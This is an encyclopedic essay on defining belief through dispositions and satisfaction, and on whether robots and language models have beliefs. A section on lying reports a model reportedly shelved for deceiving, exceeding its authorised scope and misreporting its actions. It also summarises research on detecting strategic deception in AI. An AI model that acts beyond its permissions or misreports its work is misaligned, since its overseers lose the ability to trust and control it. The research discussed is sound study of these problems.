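# Defining belief by dispositions and satisfaction, and attributing it to AI systems

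## What is said when a belief is attributed

To attribute a belief is to say that a person, an animal or a machine believes some proposition, for example that a neighbour believes the shops are shut, or that a chess program believes its queen is in danger. People do this constantly, mostly to explain or predict what someone does. Philosophers disagree about what such a statement means. Some define believing as being disposed to act, speak and feel in certain ways. Others define it by satisfaction, as being in a state that leads to actions that would fulfil the believer's wishes if the proposition were true. Roderick Chisholm, an American philosopher, argued in the 1950s that definitions of this kind keep having to use words such as "believes" and "takes" to get ordinary cases right. The question now extends to computer systems, since researchers and journalists regularly describe them as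 believing, knowing and lying.

### An attitude to a proposition

Philosophers use the word "belief" more widely than most people do. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), the term covers every case of taking something to be so, including mundane beliefs, such as that one has a head or that there is a mug on the desk. English speakers often reserve "I believe that" for articles of faith or things they are unsure of, as Mandelbaum and Ballarini observe in *Belief* (2025), but the philosophical sense implies neither fervour nor doubt.

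What somebody believes is a proposition, which is roughly whatever a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition, so an English speaker and a German speaker can believe the same thing. Believing is one of many attitudes that a subject can take to a proposition, which philosophers call propositional attitudes. Reports of them consist of a subject, an attitude verb and a clause beginning with "that". Ahmed may hope that there is intelligent life near Alpha Centauri, while somebody else fears or doubts the same proposition. Such reports can be true whether or not there is any life there, and Chisholm built much of his case on this feature. A theory of belief has to explain what must hold of a subject for its attitude to be believing rather than, for instance, hoping or imagining.

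At any given moment, people aren't thinking about most of their beliefs. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harry thinks that plaid ties are hideous, but the thought rarely crosses his mind. When it does, he has a momentary, or "occurrent", belief. The rest of the time, even when he is asleep or busy, he still has the standing belief. People would also immediately agree to some things they have never considered, such as that there are fewer than 11 planets. Some philosophers count these as tacit beliefs.

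Belief also seems to come in degrees. Philosophers and statisticians write a degree of belief, or credence, as a number between 0 (certainty that the proposition is false) and 1 (certainty that it is true), and they commonly explain the number in terms of betting. Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed should pay up to 75 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the restaurant is open, and so has a credence of 0.75 that it is open.

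### The robot and the second drawer

In *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, imagines a robot that works as a nurse's assistant. In a slightly adapted version of his example, the robot leaves a client's pills in the second drawer, and someone moves them while it is out of the room. At pill time the robot comes back and rolls to the second drawer.

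It is natural to say that the robot believes the pills are in the second drawer. This belief explains the robot's route, which the pills' actual position cannot do because they are somewhere else. Developmental psychologists use the same mismatch between belief and fact in the "false belief" task, in which an object is moved without somebody seeing. Schwitzgebel adds that a sophisticated robot would also tell other people that the pills are in the drawer. On finding the drawer empty, it would ask whether somebody had moved them, and then search or call for help, or at least not hold out an empty hand to the client. A trolley on a rail that stops at the second drawer every day at noon would do none of this, and few people would say it has a belief. Schwitzgebel thinks that full belief also involves conscious experience, so he does not say that the robot literally believes.

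Besides its belief about the drawer, the robot has the goal of getting the client her pills. When the drawer turns out to be empty, the belief is false and the goal, or desire if the robot has desires, is unsatisfied. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* describes this difference in the usual way, as one of direction of fit. A belief is true if the world is the way the subject believes it to be, and a mismatch is a fault in the belief. A desire is satisfied if the world comes to be the way the subject wants it, and a mismatch does not mean that anyone has made an error. The robot should revise its belief to match the empty drawer, but it should not change its goal just because the client doesn't have her pills.

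Whether a belief is true therefore doesn't determine whether the desire is satisfied. The robot might be right about the drawer and fail because the drawer is locked, or it might be wrong and succeed because a nurse hands it the pills on the way. But truth and satisfaction are connected, and much of the philosophy of belief depends on how. Mandelbaum and Ballarini generalise that believing something typically causes a person to behave in ways that would tend to satisfy their desires if the belief were true. If the pills had been where the robot left them, rolling to the second drawer would have got the client her medicine. Satisfaction-based definitions define belief by this connection.

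### Dispositions and how something can mask them

The other family of definitions needs the notion of a disposition, for which the standard example is fragility. A wine glass is fragile even if it sits in a cupboard for fifty years and never breaks. To call it fragile is to describe what it would do: if someone struck it, it would break. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) states the general version, the simple conditional analysis, along these lines:

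An object is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C were the case.

Standing belief fits this model well. Even when the robot is motionless on its charger, it can be true that it would roll to the second drawer if pill time came.

Packing material creates a problem for the simple analysis. A carefully wrapped glass does not break when struck, so the conditional is false, but most people would say that the glass is as fragile as ever. On this view the packing masks the disposition, which means that it leaves the disposition in place but blocks the process that would have led from the blow to the breakage. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen defend the simple analysis by denying this description. They hold that the wrapped glass is no longer disposed to break when struck, and has only the more complicated disposition to break when struck without packing. Their reply implies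 that two glasses alike in every internal respect can differ in their dispositions because one of them is in a box. Philosophers who think that a thing's dispositions depend only on what the thing itself is like reject this implication.

Masks matter a great deal for belief because people often hide their opinions. A Muscovite in 1937 who thought Stalin's purges wrong would have had good reason never to say so. A dispositionalist can say that this person was disposed to condemn the purges all along, but that fear masked the disposition. A locked door could similarly mask the pill robot's disposition.

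Trouble also arises when something behaves as if it had a disposition it lacks. David Lewis imagined a Hater of Styrofoam who tears apart any styrofoam dish he hears someone strike. A dish within his earshot would break if struck, but it only mimics fragility. If a technician down the corridor were steering the pill robot by remote control, the robot would roll to the second drawer without having the relevant disposition itself, and the belief, if there was one, would be the technician's.

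### Language models and language agents

Most current arguments about machine belief concern language models rather than robots. A language model is a mathematical function, and Keeling and Street (2024) describe how it works in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*. The input is a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. The output is an estimated probability, for each token in the vocabulary, that it comes next. To produce text, a computer picks one token at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the sequence, feeds the longer sequence back in and repeats. Engineers create the function by training a neural network, typically one with hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers, to predict the next token in huge quantities of text.

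A language agent is a system built around a language model so that it can act over time. Liu, Arumugam and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents*, list the usual additions: goals and planning, a lasting memory, and tools that the model can operate. They mention uses from writing software to controlling robots. In the design that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe, the agent keeps files in ordinary English that list its observations, plans, desires and beliefs, and the model consults them to decide what to do next. They note that a language model by itself cannot form memories or carry out long-term plans. The pill robot could well be a language agent with a line about the second drawer in one of its files, but the file's name cannot settle whether that line is a belief.

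### Meaning, truth and evidence

Suppose two people disagree over whether the robot believes the pills are in the second drawer. They may mean different things by "believes" when they apply it to robots. They may mean the same thing but disagree about what would have to happen inside the robot, or in its behaviour, for the sentence to be true. Or they may agree on all that, but one of them thinks a single trip to a drawer is poor evidence. These questions of meaning, truth and evidence are separate, and answering one does not automatically answer the others.

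Keeling and Street distinguish what researchers mean when they attribute credences to language models from whether those attributions are true. They argue that the researchers are speaking literally. Researchers attribute confidence about all sorts of subjects, not just about which token follows which, so "the model is 75% confident" is not merely shorthand for a next-token probability. Many researchers also want honest models, not just useful numbers. Some worry that a model could give well-calibrated estimates simply by imitating a well-calibrated person, which makes sense only if they think the model has some real confidence to report. Keeling and Street find it plausible that language models do have credences, but they consider the evidence inconclusive.

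Keeling and Street are most sceptical about evidence. One common technique is to ask a model the same question many times. If it names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 trials out of 100, the experimenter infers a confidence of about 95%. But the spread of answers depends partly on temperature, a setting chosen by the user that controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. Lowering the temperature makes the answers more uniform, but presumably doesn't make the model surer of its facts. Keeling and Street think experimenters can avoid this distortion by using the temperature from training and sampling from the full range of tokens, but they still see no established reason why the spread of answers should reveal a credence.

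People easily confuse the evidence that someone has a belief with what makes it true that they have it. Behaviour is the main evidence anyone has about what others believe, but it does not follow that belief is nothing more than behaviour. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, dispositionalists and their opponents agree that patterns of behaviour are evidence of belief. They disagree about whether belief involves anything beyond the relevant dispositions.

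Readers who define belief differently can draw different conclusions from the same experiment. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave each model 16 different prompts about each of 500 cases in each of three domains, including screening patients for kidney disease. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They then tested whether a single number per case, inferred from some of the answers and read as a degree of belief, would predict the rest. For highly capable models, it ranked the held-out answers correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time. Smolin and Wilder conclude that "belief" is a useful idea for predicting such models in these settings, and they leave aside what belief fundamentally is. A dispositionalist may see that coherence as part of the belief itself, while someone who thinks belief requires a particular kind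 of inner state will see it as a symptom and want to know what produces it.

### Lying, being mistaken and knowing better

In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) that the model had fallen short on safety. Gangwar (2026) stated the reason more bluntly in the headline *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, gave the underlying finding. According to the company's head of safety, the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, on staying within its authorised scope and on reporting the actions it had taken.

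Saying that a model lied attributes a belief to it, whereas saying that it scored poorly at reporting its own actions does not. On the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, a liar makes a statement that she believes to be false, so a false statement is not necessarily a lie. Suppose that a model reports having run a test that it never ran. The report is a lie only if the model believed that the test had not been run. Calling it an honest mistake instead attributes to the model the belief that the test had been run. The only way to attribute no belief at all is to treat the report like a misprint in a railway timetable. Saying that the model "knows better" also attributes a belief on most accounts of knowledge, which treat knowing something as a way of believing it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) lists deception,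 intention and agency among the ideas that rest on belief, and notes that there is no universally accepted theory of belief.

People who test AI systems face this problem in practice. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, consider what it would take to build a detector for strategic deception, meaning systematic attempts to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring something about. To check such a detector, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and the labels depend on claims about what the model believes and wants. It is often hard to say where a model's behaviour falls between that of a stick insect, which misleads birds without trying to, and that of a poker player, who bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to think. Smith and colleagues also found that a prompt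 can sometimes appear to change what a model believes, so a model that asserts something in one conversation and denies it in another may be sincere both times rather than lying in one of them.

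## Belief as a pattern of dispositions

In the eighteenth century, David Hume thought that to believe an idea was to feel it with a force or vivacity that a merely imagined idea lacks. Dispositionalists deny that belief is a feeling or an event. In *The Dispositional Analysis*, one of his Gifford Lectures, the Oxford philosopher H. H. Price compared belief to a taste for oysters. Acquiring or losing the taste is an event, but in between the person simply has it.

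Dispositionalists disagree about which dispositions make up a belief. Some count only dispositions to act, while others add dispositions to speak, infer and feel. Their definitions give different results for people who keep an opinion secret, people who are paralysed, actors and liars, and people whose words and deeds conflict.

### Readiness to act

Alexander Bain, a Scottish philosopher and psychologist, wrote in 1859 that belief "has no meaning except in reference to our actions". Price, in the *Introduction* to his lectures, credits Bain with an early and rather oversimplified statement of the dispositional view. Engel (2005), in *Belief as a Disposition to Act*, reports that a member of Charles Sanders Peirce's discussion club kept urging Bain's definition of belief as what a man is prepared to act upon. Peirce, an American philosopher, later called pragmatism scarcely more than a corollary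 of that definition.

A person can be prepared to act without ever acting, so Bain's definition already allows for beliefs that never have any effect. Peirce added that not every habit is a belief. A man who always puts his left leg into his trousers first probably won't picture this when he imagines getting dressed. But if he believes that fire is dangerous and imagines one breaking out beside him, he will also imagine himself jumping back. This imagined rehearsal will then affect what he does in a real fire.

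In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle described many more ways in which a person can show a belief. His example is a skater who believes the ice is dangerously thin. She says so without hesitation, objects when other people deny it and draws conclusions from it. She also skates warily, shudders, imagines disasters and warns others. Philosophers call a disposition that can show in many ways "multi-track". Hardness is also multi-track, because a hard object resists dents, scratches softer things and rings when someone strikes it, whereas salt shows its solubility only by dissolving.

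Suppose the skater warns no one because she would like a rival to fall in. She still skates warily and imagines the accident, so she fits most of Ryle's pattern. Ryle is known as a behaviourist, someone who reduces the mind to outward behaviour, but his pattern includes shuddering and imagining disasters, which are partly private. Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, therefore claims Ryle, "a bit optimistically", as a wavering forerunner of his own view.

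### Price on acting as if something were true

Price began with a narrow definition, which he adapted from an earlier one by R. B. Braithwaite:

A person believes p if and only if they are disposed to act as if p were true, and they sometimes entertain p.

To entertain a proposition is to have it in mind, whether or not one accepts it. Price needed to make entertaining a proposition a condition of believing it because people ate as if vitamins were good for them long before anyone had the concept of a vitamin.

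The phrase "as if p were true" is hard to define without mentioning belief. A man who firmly believes that toadstools are poisonous may still eat one because he mistakes it for a mushroom. He acts as if his belief were false because he doesn't realise that it applies to what he is eating. If the definition also requires him to believe that it applies, it uses belief to define belief, which is the kind of circularity that Chisholm made famous.

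Price tried to avoid the circle with an idea from the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey. When people come to believe something, they add it to their stock of premises and are then disposed to use it in working out what to do. They usually use premises in combination, so someone who believes that the bus will be crowded might arrive early, cycle, ask for a lift or walk, depending on their other premises. The man at breakfast still has his premise about toadstools, but not the premise that there is a toadstool in front of him. Price thought that this version wasn't circular, but it depends on a difference between relying on a premise and adopting one for the sake of argument, and it isn't obvious how to explain that difference without mentioning belief.

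The narrow definition is appealing partly because it fits the proverb that actions speak louder than words. Price imagines a man who says that nobody can do a good day's work without a good night's sleep, but repeatedly stays up playing bridge until half past one before a heavy day. We may be tempted to conclude that he doesn't really believe what he says.

Price warns that this inference is often unsafe. Another man says he believes that coal gas and air explode, then smells something odd in his cellar and strikes a match. He may want the insurance money, in which case he is acting on his belief, or he may have a heavy cold and not recognise the smell. He may also have panicked. People say that someone has "lost his head" precisely when he believes something and fails to act on it. Panic masks his disposition to act on the belief, as wrapping masks a glass's disposition to break.

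The story of King Canute presents the opposite difficulty. His courtiers claimed that he ruled the sea, so he sat on the shore and ordered the tide to go back. He acted as if the claim were true because he thought it false and wanted to disprove it. The stock of premises still identifies his belief correctly, since he was reasoning from the premise that the sea would ignore him. Liars also reason from what they really think, including what they think their listeners will believe. But a single action is compatible with almost any belief, given suitable goals and other premises, so an observer usually needs a long run of behaviour to tell which belief a person holds.

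Price's most damaging cases are beliefs that never affect what anyone does. He believed, on the authority of geologists, that land once joined Britain to the Continent, but he had never had occasion to act on this belief. The narrow definition allows him the belief, because he would act on it if an occasion arose. But if only deeds count as evidence, neither he nor anyone else could find out that he had the belief, yet he was quite sure that he had it.

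### Price's wider version

In *Another Version of the Dispositional Analysis*, Price no longer treats action as the only sign of belief. Inaction can also be a sign, as when a passenger leaves the map closed because he thinks the driver is on the right road. Hope and fear depend on belief too, since people hope only for what they consider possible but not certain. A belief can also lead to doubt, as when someone who thinks he left his umbrella on the bus doubts that he will get it back.

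Price puts most weight on surprise. He thinks surprise at finding p false is about the strongest evidence there can be that someone believed p, and that the more surprised they are, the more strongly they believed it. For example, if he believes a colleague has gone away for the weekend, he is a little surprised to see a light in the colleague's rooms.

*The Dispositional Analysis: Inference and Assent* adds two more manifestations. One is inference, through which belief spreads from a proposition to its consequences. If a man says that a college quadrangle is square and two minutes later isn't at all surprised to find one side three yards longer than another, we have reason to doubt that he believed it. The other is assent, the conscious act of considering a proposition and accepting it. Price treats assent as one symptom of belief among many, whereas earlier philosophers had identified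 belief with it. He calls belief a "multiform disposition".

The wider version deals much better with people who do not or cannot act on their beliefs. The silent Muscovite may behave in public like a loyal citizen, but privately he agrees that the purges are wrong and dreads the next arrest. A paralysed woman who thinks that it is raining can still be surprised when the curtains open on a blue sky. Ordinary liars inwardly deny what they say aloud, which reveals what they believe, at least to themselves.

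Self-deceivers are a harder case, since they also say the false thing to themselves. Price thinks that someone can show nearly all the other signs of believing p and yet sincerely reject p whenever he considers it. A conceited man may show in many ways that he thinks his institution could not manage without him, yet sincerely deny thinking so. Price calls this an unconscious belief. He admits that this is partly a choice of terminology, but prefers the term because it draws attention to how much the man has in common with an ordinary believer.

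### Marcus and states of affairs

The American logician Ruth Barcan Marcus returned to action in 1990, but built the believer's motives into the definition. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, quote her formula, which amounts to this:

x believes that S if and only if, given x's desires and needs and the external circumstances, x is disposed to act as if the state of affairs S obtained.

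Because the formula mentions desires, two people can both believe that it will rain even if one takes an umbrella and the other, who enjoys getting wet, does not. The formula also relates the believer to a state of affairs, actual or not, rather than to a sentence. An animal without language can therefore have beliefs, and a person can sincerely assent to a sentence without believing what it expresses. Marcus even held that nobody can believe an impossibility. On her view, a pupil who writes that 3 × 17 is 61 has assented to something but does not believe it, because there is no possible state of affairs in which it is true, and so she cannot act as if it were.

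On this view, speaking is one kind of action, and it counts no more than other kinds in determining what someone believes. Suppose a patient insists that an impostor has replaced her husband, but goes on cooking his dinner and asking about his day. Psychiatrists and philosophers have long argued about whether delusions are beliefs. According to *The Status of Delusion in the Light of Marcus's Revisionary Proposals* (2013), Marcus's view makes it more useful to ask instead whether the patient genuinely believes what she says.

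The Muscovite is a harder case for Marcus. He needs to stay alive, so he is disposed to act as if the purges were right, which seems to give him the belief he rejects. Marcus could answer that he is acting as if informers were listening, and would behave differently if they were not. This answer works for the Muscovite because there are realistic circumstances in which he would speak. It doesn't work for the "weather watchers" imagined by the philosopher Galen Strawson, who have opinions and wishes about the weather but are by nature unable to act on them. A definition that mentions only action leaves them with no beliefs, unless it appeals to what they would do if they were a different kind of creature.

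### Schwitzgebel's stereotypes

Schwitzgebel's definition keeps the breadth of Price's wider version and adds an account of how much of the pattern a believer needs. It rests on the notion of a stereotype, a cluster of properties that people associate with something. Tigers are stereotypically striped and four-legged, though a white tiger with three legs is still a tiger. Some stereotypes consist of dispositions. A hot-tempered person is disposed to respond angrily to small provocations and to cool off slowly after a fight. For Schwitzgebel, each belief has a stereotype of this second sort:

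A person believes that p if and only if their dispositions match the stereotype for believing that p closely enough, and in the respects that matter in the context.

His standard example is the belief that there is beer in the fridge. Some of the relevant dispositions are behavioural, such as going to the fridge when one wants a beer. Others are cognitive, which lead to further mental states, such as concluding that there is beer in the house. The rest are phenomenal, which are dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as feeling surprised at finding the fridge empty. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for the belief. Even inner assent is not enough, since people sometimes assent to sentences they don't understand.

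Each disposition holds only other things being equal. Joe may believe there is beer in his fridge but not offer any to a thirsty guest because he is stingy, or because speaking would set off a bomb. Schwitzgebel says that such circumstances excuse Joe from showing the disposition, and that an excused failure does not count against the belief at all. If Joe denies having any beer and isn't lying, under pressure or confused about the question, nothing excuses him, and he probably doesn't realise the beer is there. Roughly, an unexcused failure suggests that more failures will follow, while an excused one is confined to special circumstances.

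Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone could turn this into a strict rule. He compares it to the generalisation that Los Angeles traffic slows down at around five on weekdays, which is true and useful although nobody can list every holiday, invasion or freak snowstorm that would make an exception. The comparison is fair, but without a strict rule, much depends on the judgement of the person attributing the belief. Two observers who disagree about whether Joe believes there is beer can also disagree about which circumstances excuse him when he doesn't fit the pattern.

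Paralysis and fear of the secret police both clearly excuse a believer from acting on a belief, and the weather watchers count as believers because they still have the thoughts and feelings. Actors pose little difficulty, because the dispositions have to hold across many situations. Someone who finds plaid dungarees hideous does not change her mind by preparing to play a woman who loves them. Schwitzgebel points out that she might even wear a pair to put off an unwanted suitor, and that being disposed to do so is part of finding them hideous. A definition based only on outward behaviour would count a flawless, lifelong liar as believing what he says, but on Schwitzgebel's definition his private thoughts would count heavily against his believing it.

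Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini prefer "narrow" definitions of belief, which leave out conscious experience, to "wide" ones, which include it. They say that Schwitzgebel has given no argument that feelings explain more than cognitive dispositions do. They also think that people could know that visiting aliens had beliefs while remaining unsure whether the aliens were conscious. In his later article on robots, Schwitzgebel appeals to what people want to know when they ask about beliefs. For example, someone with a new boyfriend cares what her friend silently thinks of him, not only what the friend says. This is a good reason to care about experience but a weaker reason to include it in the definition of belief, because a friend who felt nothing might still have an opinion. Schwitzgebel concedes that intuitions probably divide over beings that behave like believers but experience nothing. He treats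 such beings as at best borderline believers, and has coined the term "belief*" for the state they would fully have.

### In-between cases

If believing something means matching a pattern of dispositions, some people will match only part of it. In one of Schwitzgebel's examples, Geraldine's teenage son smokes marijuana. Over lunch she sincerely denies it and criticises a friend whose daughter takes drugs. But she is suspicious when her son comes home late with bloodshot eyes, and in some moods she would tell her therapist that he smokes. Schwitzgebel says that while Geraldine is absorbed in a client's account and not thinking about her son, she is in between believing and not believing that he smokes.

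Geraldine is quite sure of one thing at lunch and quite sure of the opposite at two in the morning. Schwitzgebel does not mean that the facts are hidden or that she is 60% confident, the way someone might be unsure about the toss of a die. Forgetting also produces in-between cases. Schwitzgebel could once easily recite the telephone number of his old apartment in Berkeley. Later he needed a prompt, and he expected that eventually he would at most be able to pick it out from a list. There need not be a moment when he stopped believing that this was his number.

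Context can determine whether to describe someone as believing something, without changing anything in their mind. For example, a child may have learned that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620 but not be sure whether the Pilgrims were refugees, warriors or Native Americans. A teacher predicting her score in a quiz on dates can say she believes that the Pilgrims landed there in 1620, but a teacher who wants to know whether she understands the history probably shouldn't.

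Schwitzgebel compares belief to personality. To be an extravert is just to be disposed to act, think and feel as extraverts do. We don't usually assume that a man who is lively with friends and silent at work must secretly be either an extravert or an introvert. *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (2012) extends the account to attitudes in general, including loving a person and hating jazz. On this view, once someone has described all of Geraldine's dispositions, there is nothing left to discover about what she really believes. Many philosophers disagree because they think something inside her determines what she believes. Still, a description of her dispositions is more informative than either "she believes it" or "she doesn't", and her husband can use it to predict how she will behave at lunch and at two in the morning.

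### Is belief a disposition at all?

Hacker, in *Of the Ontology of Belief* (2003), argues that all these definitions put belief in the wrong category. In ordinary speech, a person's dispositions are lasting traits of health, temperament or character, such as irritability. Nobody has a cheerful disposition for only two minutes, or one that never shows, but people can believe a piece of gossip for a moment and then forget it. A belief is also not a trait, since saying that someone believes a friend is arriving on the 12.53 does not describe their character.

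A dispositionalist can reply that philosophers use "disposition" in the broader sense that also applies to a wine glass. Price had pointed out that sealing wax is adhesive for only about ten seconds after it leaves the flame, and that a motorist may believe for a second or two that a mirage is water. Hacker objects to drawing conclusions about people from sealing wax, but the motorist example is enough for the reply. For that second or two, the motorist would say there was water ahead if a passenger asked him.

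Hacker expects his opponents to retreat to this broader sense, and argues that belief is not a tendency or a liability to act either. Foxes behave as if protein were nutritious, but it would be absurd to say that they believe it. A person sworn to secrecy may believe something and never act on it. And someone is liable to take an umbrella because she believes it will rain, so her belief cannot consist in that liability. The foxes and the secret are problems mainly for the narrower definitions, since foxes have almost none of the rest of the pattern and an oath obviously excuses the failure to act. A dispositionalist can answer the umbrella argument by saying that a whole pattern explains its parts. For example, a man snaps at a waiter because he is bad-tempered, although his bad temper consists partly in being disposed to snap at waiters.

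Hacker's argument about reasons is stronger. Explaining an action by a trait presents it as typical of the person, whereas explaining it by a belief gives the person's own reason for it, as in "She took an umbrella because she believed it would rain." Treating belief as a bare readiness to behave in certain ways leaves out this reason. Price's account of belief as a stock of premises avoids the problem, because to be disposed to use p as a premise is to be disposed to treat p as a reason. Hacker's own account of the difference between believing p and merely entertaining it is very similar, and a dispositionalist could adopt it almost unchanged. On his account, the believer accepts p, other things being equal, as a reason for thinking, feeling or acting in some way if suitable circumstances arise.

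He also notes that "I believe it is raining, but it isn't" is a kind of contradiction, whereas "I tend to behave as if it were raining, but it isn't" is merely odd. People also normally find out whether they believe it is raining by thinking about the weather, not by reviewing their own conduct. Price saw this difficulty for the dispositional view, which seemed to require him to learn what he believed in the way he might learn that he was timid. His wider version reduces the difficulty, because when someone considers whether it is raining and finds herself assenting, her assent manifests the belief and is good though fallible evidence of it. Sincerely denying that it is raining also departs from the pattern for believing that it is, so anyone who sincerely uttered Hacker's first sentence would be giving evidence against its first half. The contradiction may amount to no more than this, since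 "She believes it is raining, but it isn't" is consistent.

Hacker's remaining point is that a believer is either right or wrong, whereas a glass is not mistaken in being fragile, nor a man in being irritable. Listing a cautious skater's dispositions does not by itself explain how she could be mistaken about the ice. A dispositionalist has to look at how those dispositions serve her when the ice is thin and when it is not. If it is thin, her caution may keep her from falling in, but if it is a foot thick, her caution needlessly spoils her skating.

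## Belief defined by what would satisfy the believer

Under satisfaction-based definitions, the cautious skater believes the ice is thin because her way of skating would serve her purposes if the ice were thin but not if it were thick. She can be mistaken because she can skate this way even when the ice is thick.

"Satisfaction" here can mean either a feeling or the fulfillment of a desire. A thirsty man who drinks feels satisfied. A woman's wish that her grandchildren prosper is satisfied if they do, even if she died years earlier. Definitions of expectation usually rely on what happens inside the subject, such as relief or surprise, while definitions of belief usually rely on whether the world turns out as the subject wanted.

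### Expectation, fulfilment and surprise

A traveller goes to the station expecting a train, finds it there, gets in and leaves on time. In *The Analysis of Mind*, Russell treated this as one of the plainest cases of verification. He explained it by causes and effects rather than by a comparison between the traveller's earlier mental image of the train and what she now sees, because he doubted that anyone could tell whether the image had stayed the same. The train verifies the expectation if its arrival gives her a "feeling of expectedness", and does so more fully if the expectation also led her to act appropriately, for instance by arriving in time. Russell held that the truth of the expectation consists in this whole experience.

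Chisholm, in *Perceiving*, built a definition from similar materials. He thought that expectation was the most promising place to try to define a mental attitude without using words such as "believes". His formula amounts to this:

S expects E if and only if S is in a bodily state that either only E's occurrence would fulfil or only E's failure to occur would disrupt.

"Fulfil" and "disrupt" then need definitions. Chisholm suggested that fulfilment might be reinforcement, the process by which a reward strengthens behaviour, and that disruption might be surprise, shock or a loss of equilibrium. A dog that hears the dinner bell may be in a state that food would reinforce and an empty bowl would disrupt. If physiologists could identify that state, they could describe the dog's expectation without mentioning anything the dog thinks. This account of expectation might then extend to belief. Chisholm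 credits C. K. Ogden and I. A. Richards with hinting that believing is "theoretically analysable" into simple expectancies. To believe that a kettle is hot might be to expect steam when one lifts the lid and pain when one touches the side.

Chisholm proposed the formula in order to attack it, using a story about a man meeting his aunt at a railway station. A simpler objection is that someone with a lottery ticket may be in a state that only winning would fulfil, even though she doesn't expect to win. The first half of the formula therefore covers hopes as well as expectations. It also fits dread badly, since someone who expects bad news gets no reward when it arrives. Both problems disappear if the definition keeps only the second half and takes disruption to be surprise. The ticket holder is not surprised to lose, and the pessimist would be surprised by good news. This version fits Price's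 view that surprise is the best evidence of belief.

### Braithwaite's springs of action

Braithwaite, whose early definition Price adapted, offered another in 1946 that does without the troublesome phrase "as if p were true". Going by Chisholm's quotation, it comes to this:

A person believes p if and only if, when an occasion relevant to p arises, they do something that will tend to satisfy their current springs of action if p is true and will not tend to satisfy them if p is false.

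Springs of action are the wants, needs and drives active in the person at the time. The definition doesn't require anyone to feel anything, because it compares the results of the same action in two circumstances.

To apply the definition to the pill robot, let p be the proposition that the pills are in the second drawer and s the robot's goal of getting the client her pills. The occasion is pill time, when the robot rolls to the second drawer, takes out whatever is there and carries it to the client. This will tend to get her the pills if they are in that drawer, but not if they are somewhere else. So the robot believes that the pills are in the second drawer, even on the day when someone has moved them.

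Both halves of the definition are necessary. The first half rules out the suggestion that the robot believes only that the pills are in one of the drawers. That could be true because they are in the third drawer, in which case the trip would fail. The second half rules out the suggestion that the robot believes that the pills are in the second drawer and that it is Tuesday. On a Wednesday that would be false, but the trip would still succeed. Engel quotes a forerunner of this second half from 1904, in which Peirce describes a belief as a habit of acting in ways that produce desired results "only if the proposition is true". Without Braithwaite's first half, this condition would mean that the robot believed everything its success required, including that the floor would bear its weight.

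Braithwaite's definition has trouble with people who take precautions. A doctor may think it unlikely that her patient swallowed a certain poison, but give him the antidote anyway because it is harmless and the poison would kill him. The antidote will tend to save him if he swallowed the poison and do nothing if he didn't. Braithwaite's definition therefore implies that she believes he swallowed it. Chisholm observed that the definition makes it difficult to distinguish believing a proposition from acting upon it, and the doctor only acts upon it. A defender would have to say that she has a low degree of belief, but degrees of belief would need another definition, such as one that measures them by choices.

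### Stalnaker's pair of definitions

Braithwaite took the believer's wants for granted. In *Inquiry* (1984), the American philosopher Robert Stalnaker defined desire in the same style as belief. Speaks (2003), in *Three Views of Language & the Mind*, quotes the two definitions, which say in effect:

A person desires that p if and only if they are disposed to act in ways that would tend to make p true if their beliefs were true.

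A person believes that p if and only if they are disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy their desires, whatever those are, in a world where p and their other beliefs were true.

A "world" is a possible world, a complete way things could be. The main addition to Braithwaite is the clause about other beliefs. Suppose a nurse has locked the second drawer without the robot's knowledge. The trip will fail even though the pills are there. But the robot also believes that the drawer is unlocked, and the trip would have succeeded in a world where both beliefs were true. The failure therefore doesn't count against attributing to the robot the belief that the pills are in the drawer.

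Speaks points out that requiring success in every world where the person's beliefs are true would be too strict, because in some of those worlds the ceiling falls on the robot as it crosses the room. He suggests looking only at the nearest world where the beliefs are true, meaning the one most like the actual world.

Defining belief and desire in terms of each other creates a new difficulty. The robot's trip to the second drawer fits the definitions equally well whether the robot believes the pills are there and wants the client to have them, or believes they are in the first drawer and wants her to go without. Speaks argues that alternatives like these would remain open even if an observer knew all of an agent's dispositions. Stalnaker agreed that this would be fatal to a theory consisting only of the two definitions.

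He therefore added a condition about causes. The believer must be in an internal state that, in optimal conditions, they would be in only because p is true. Optimal conditions exclude illusions, drugs and other sources of error, so a person in ordinary conditions can still have false beliefs. The condition is easy to meet. Stalnaker noted that even a shiny enough bald head meets it, because it reflects its surroundings, though it believes nothing about them. The connection with action is supposed to distinguish beliefs from other such states.

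Speaks doubts that it can. In one of his examples, a woman's skin and the air around her are both 97.6°F. She has noticed that it is hot but has no opinion about the exact temperature. Because she dislikes heat, she is disposed to look for air conditioning, and her skin's temperature is one of the causes. The theory seems to imply that she believes the air is 97.6°F.

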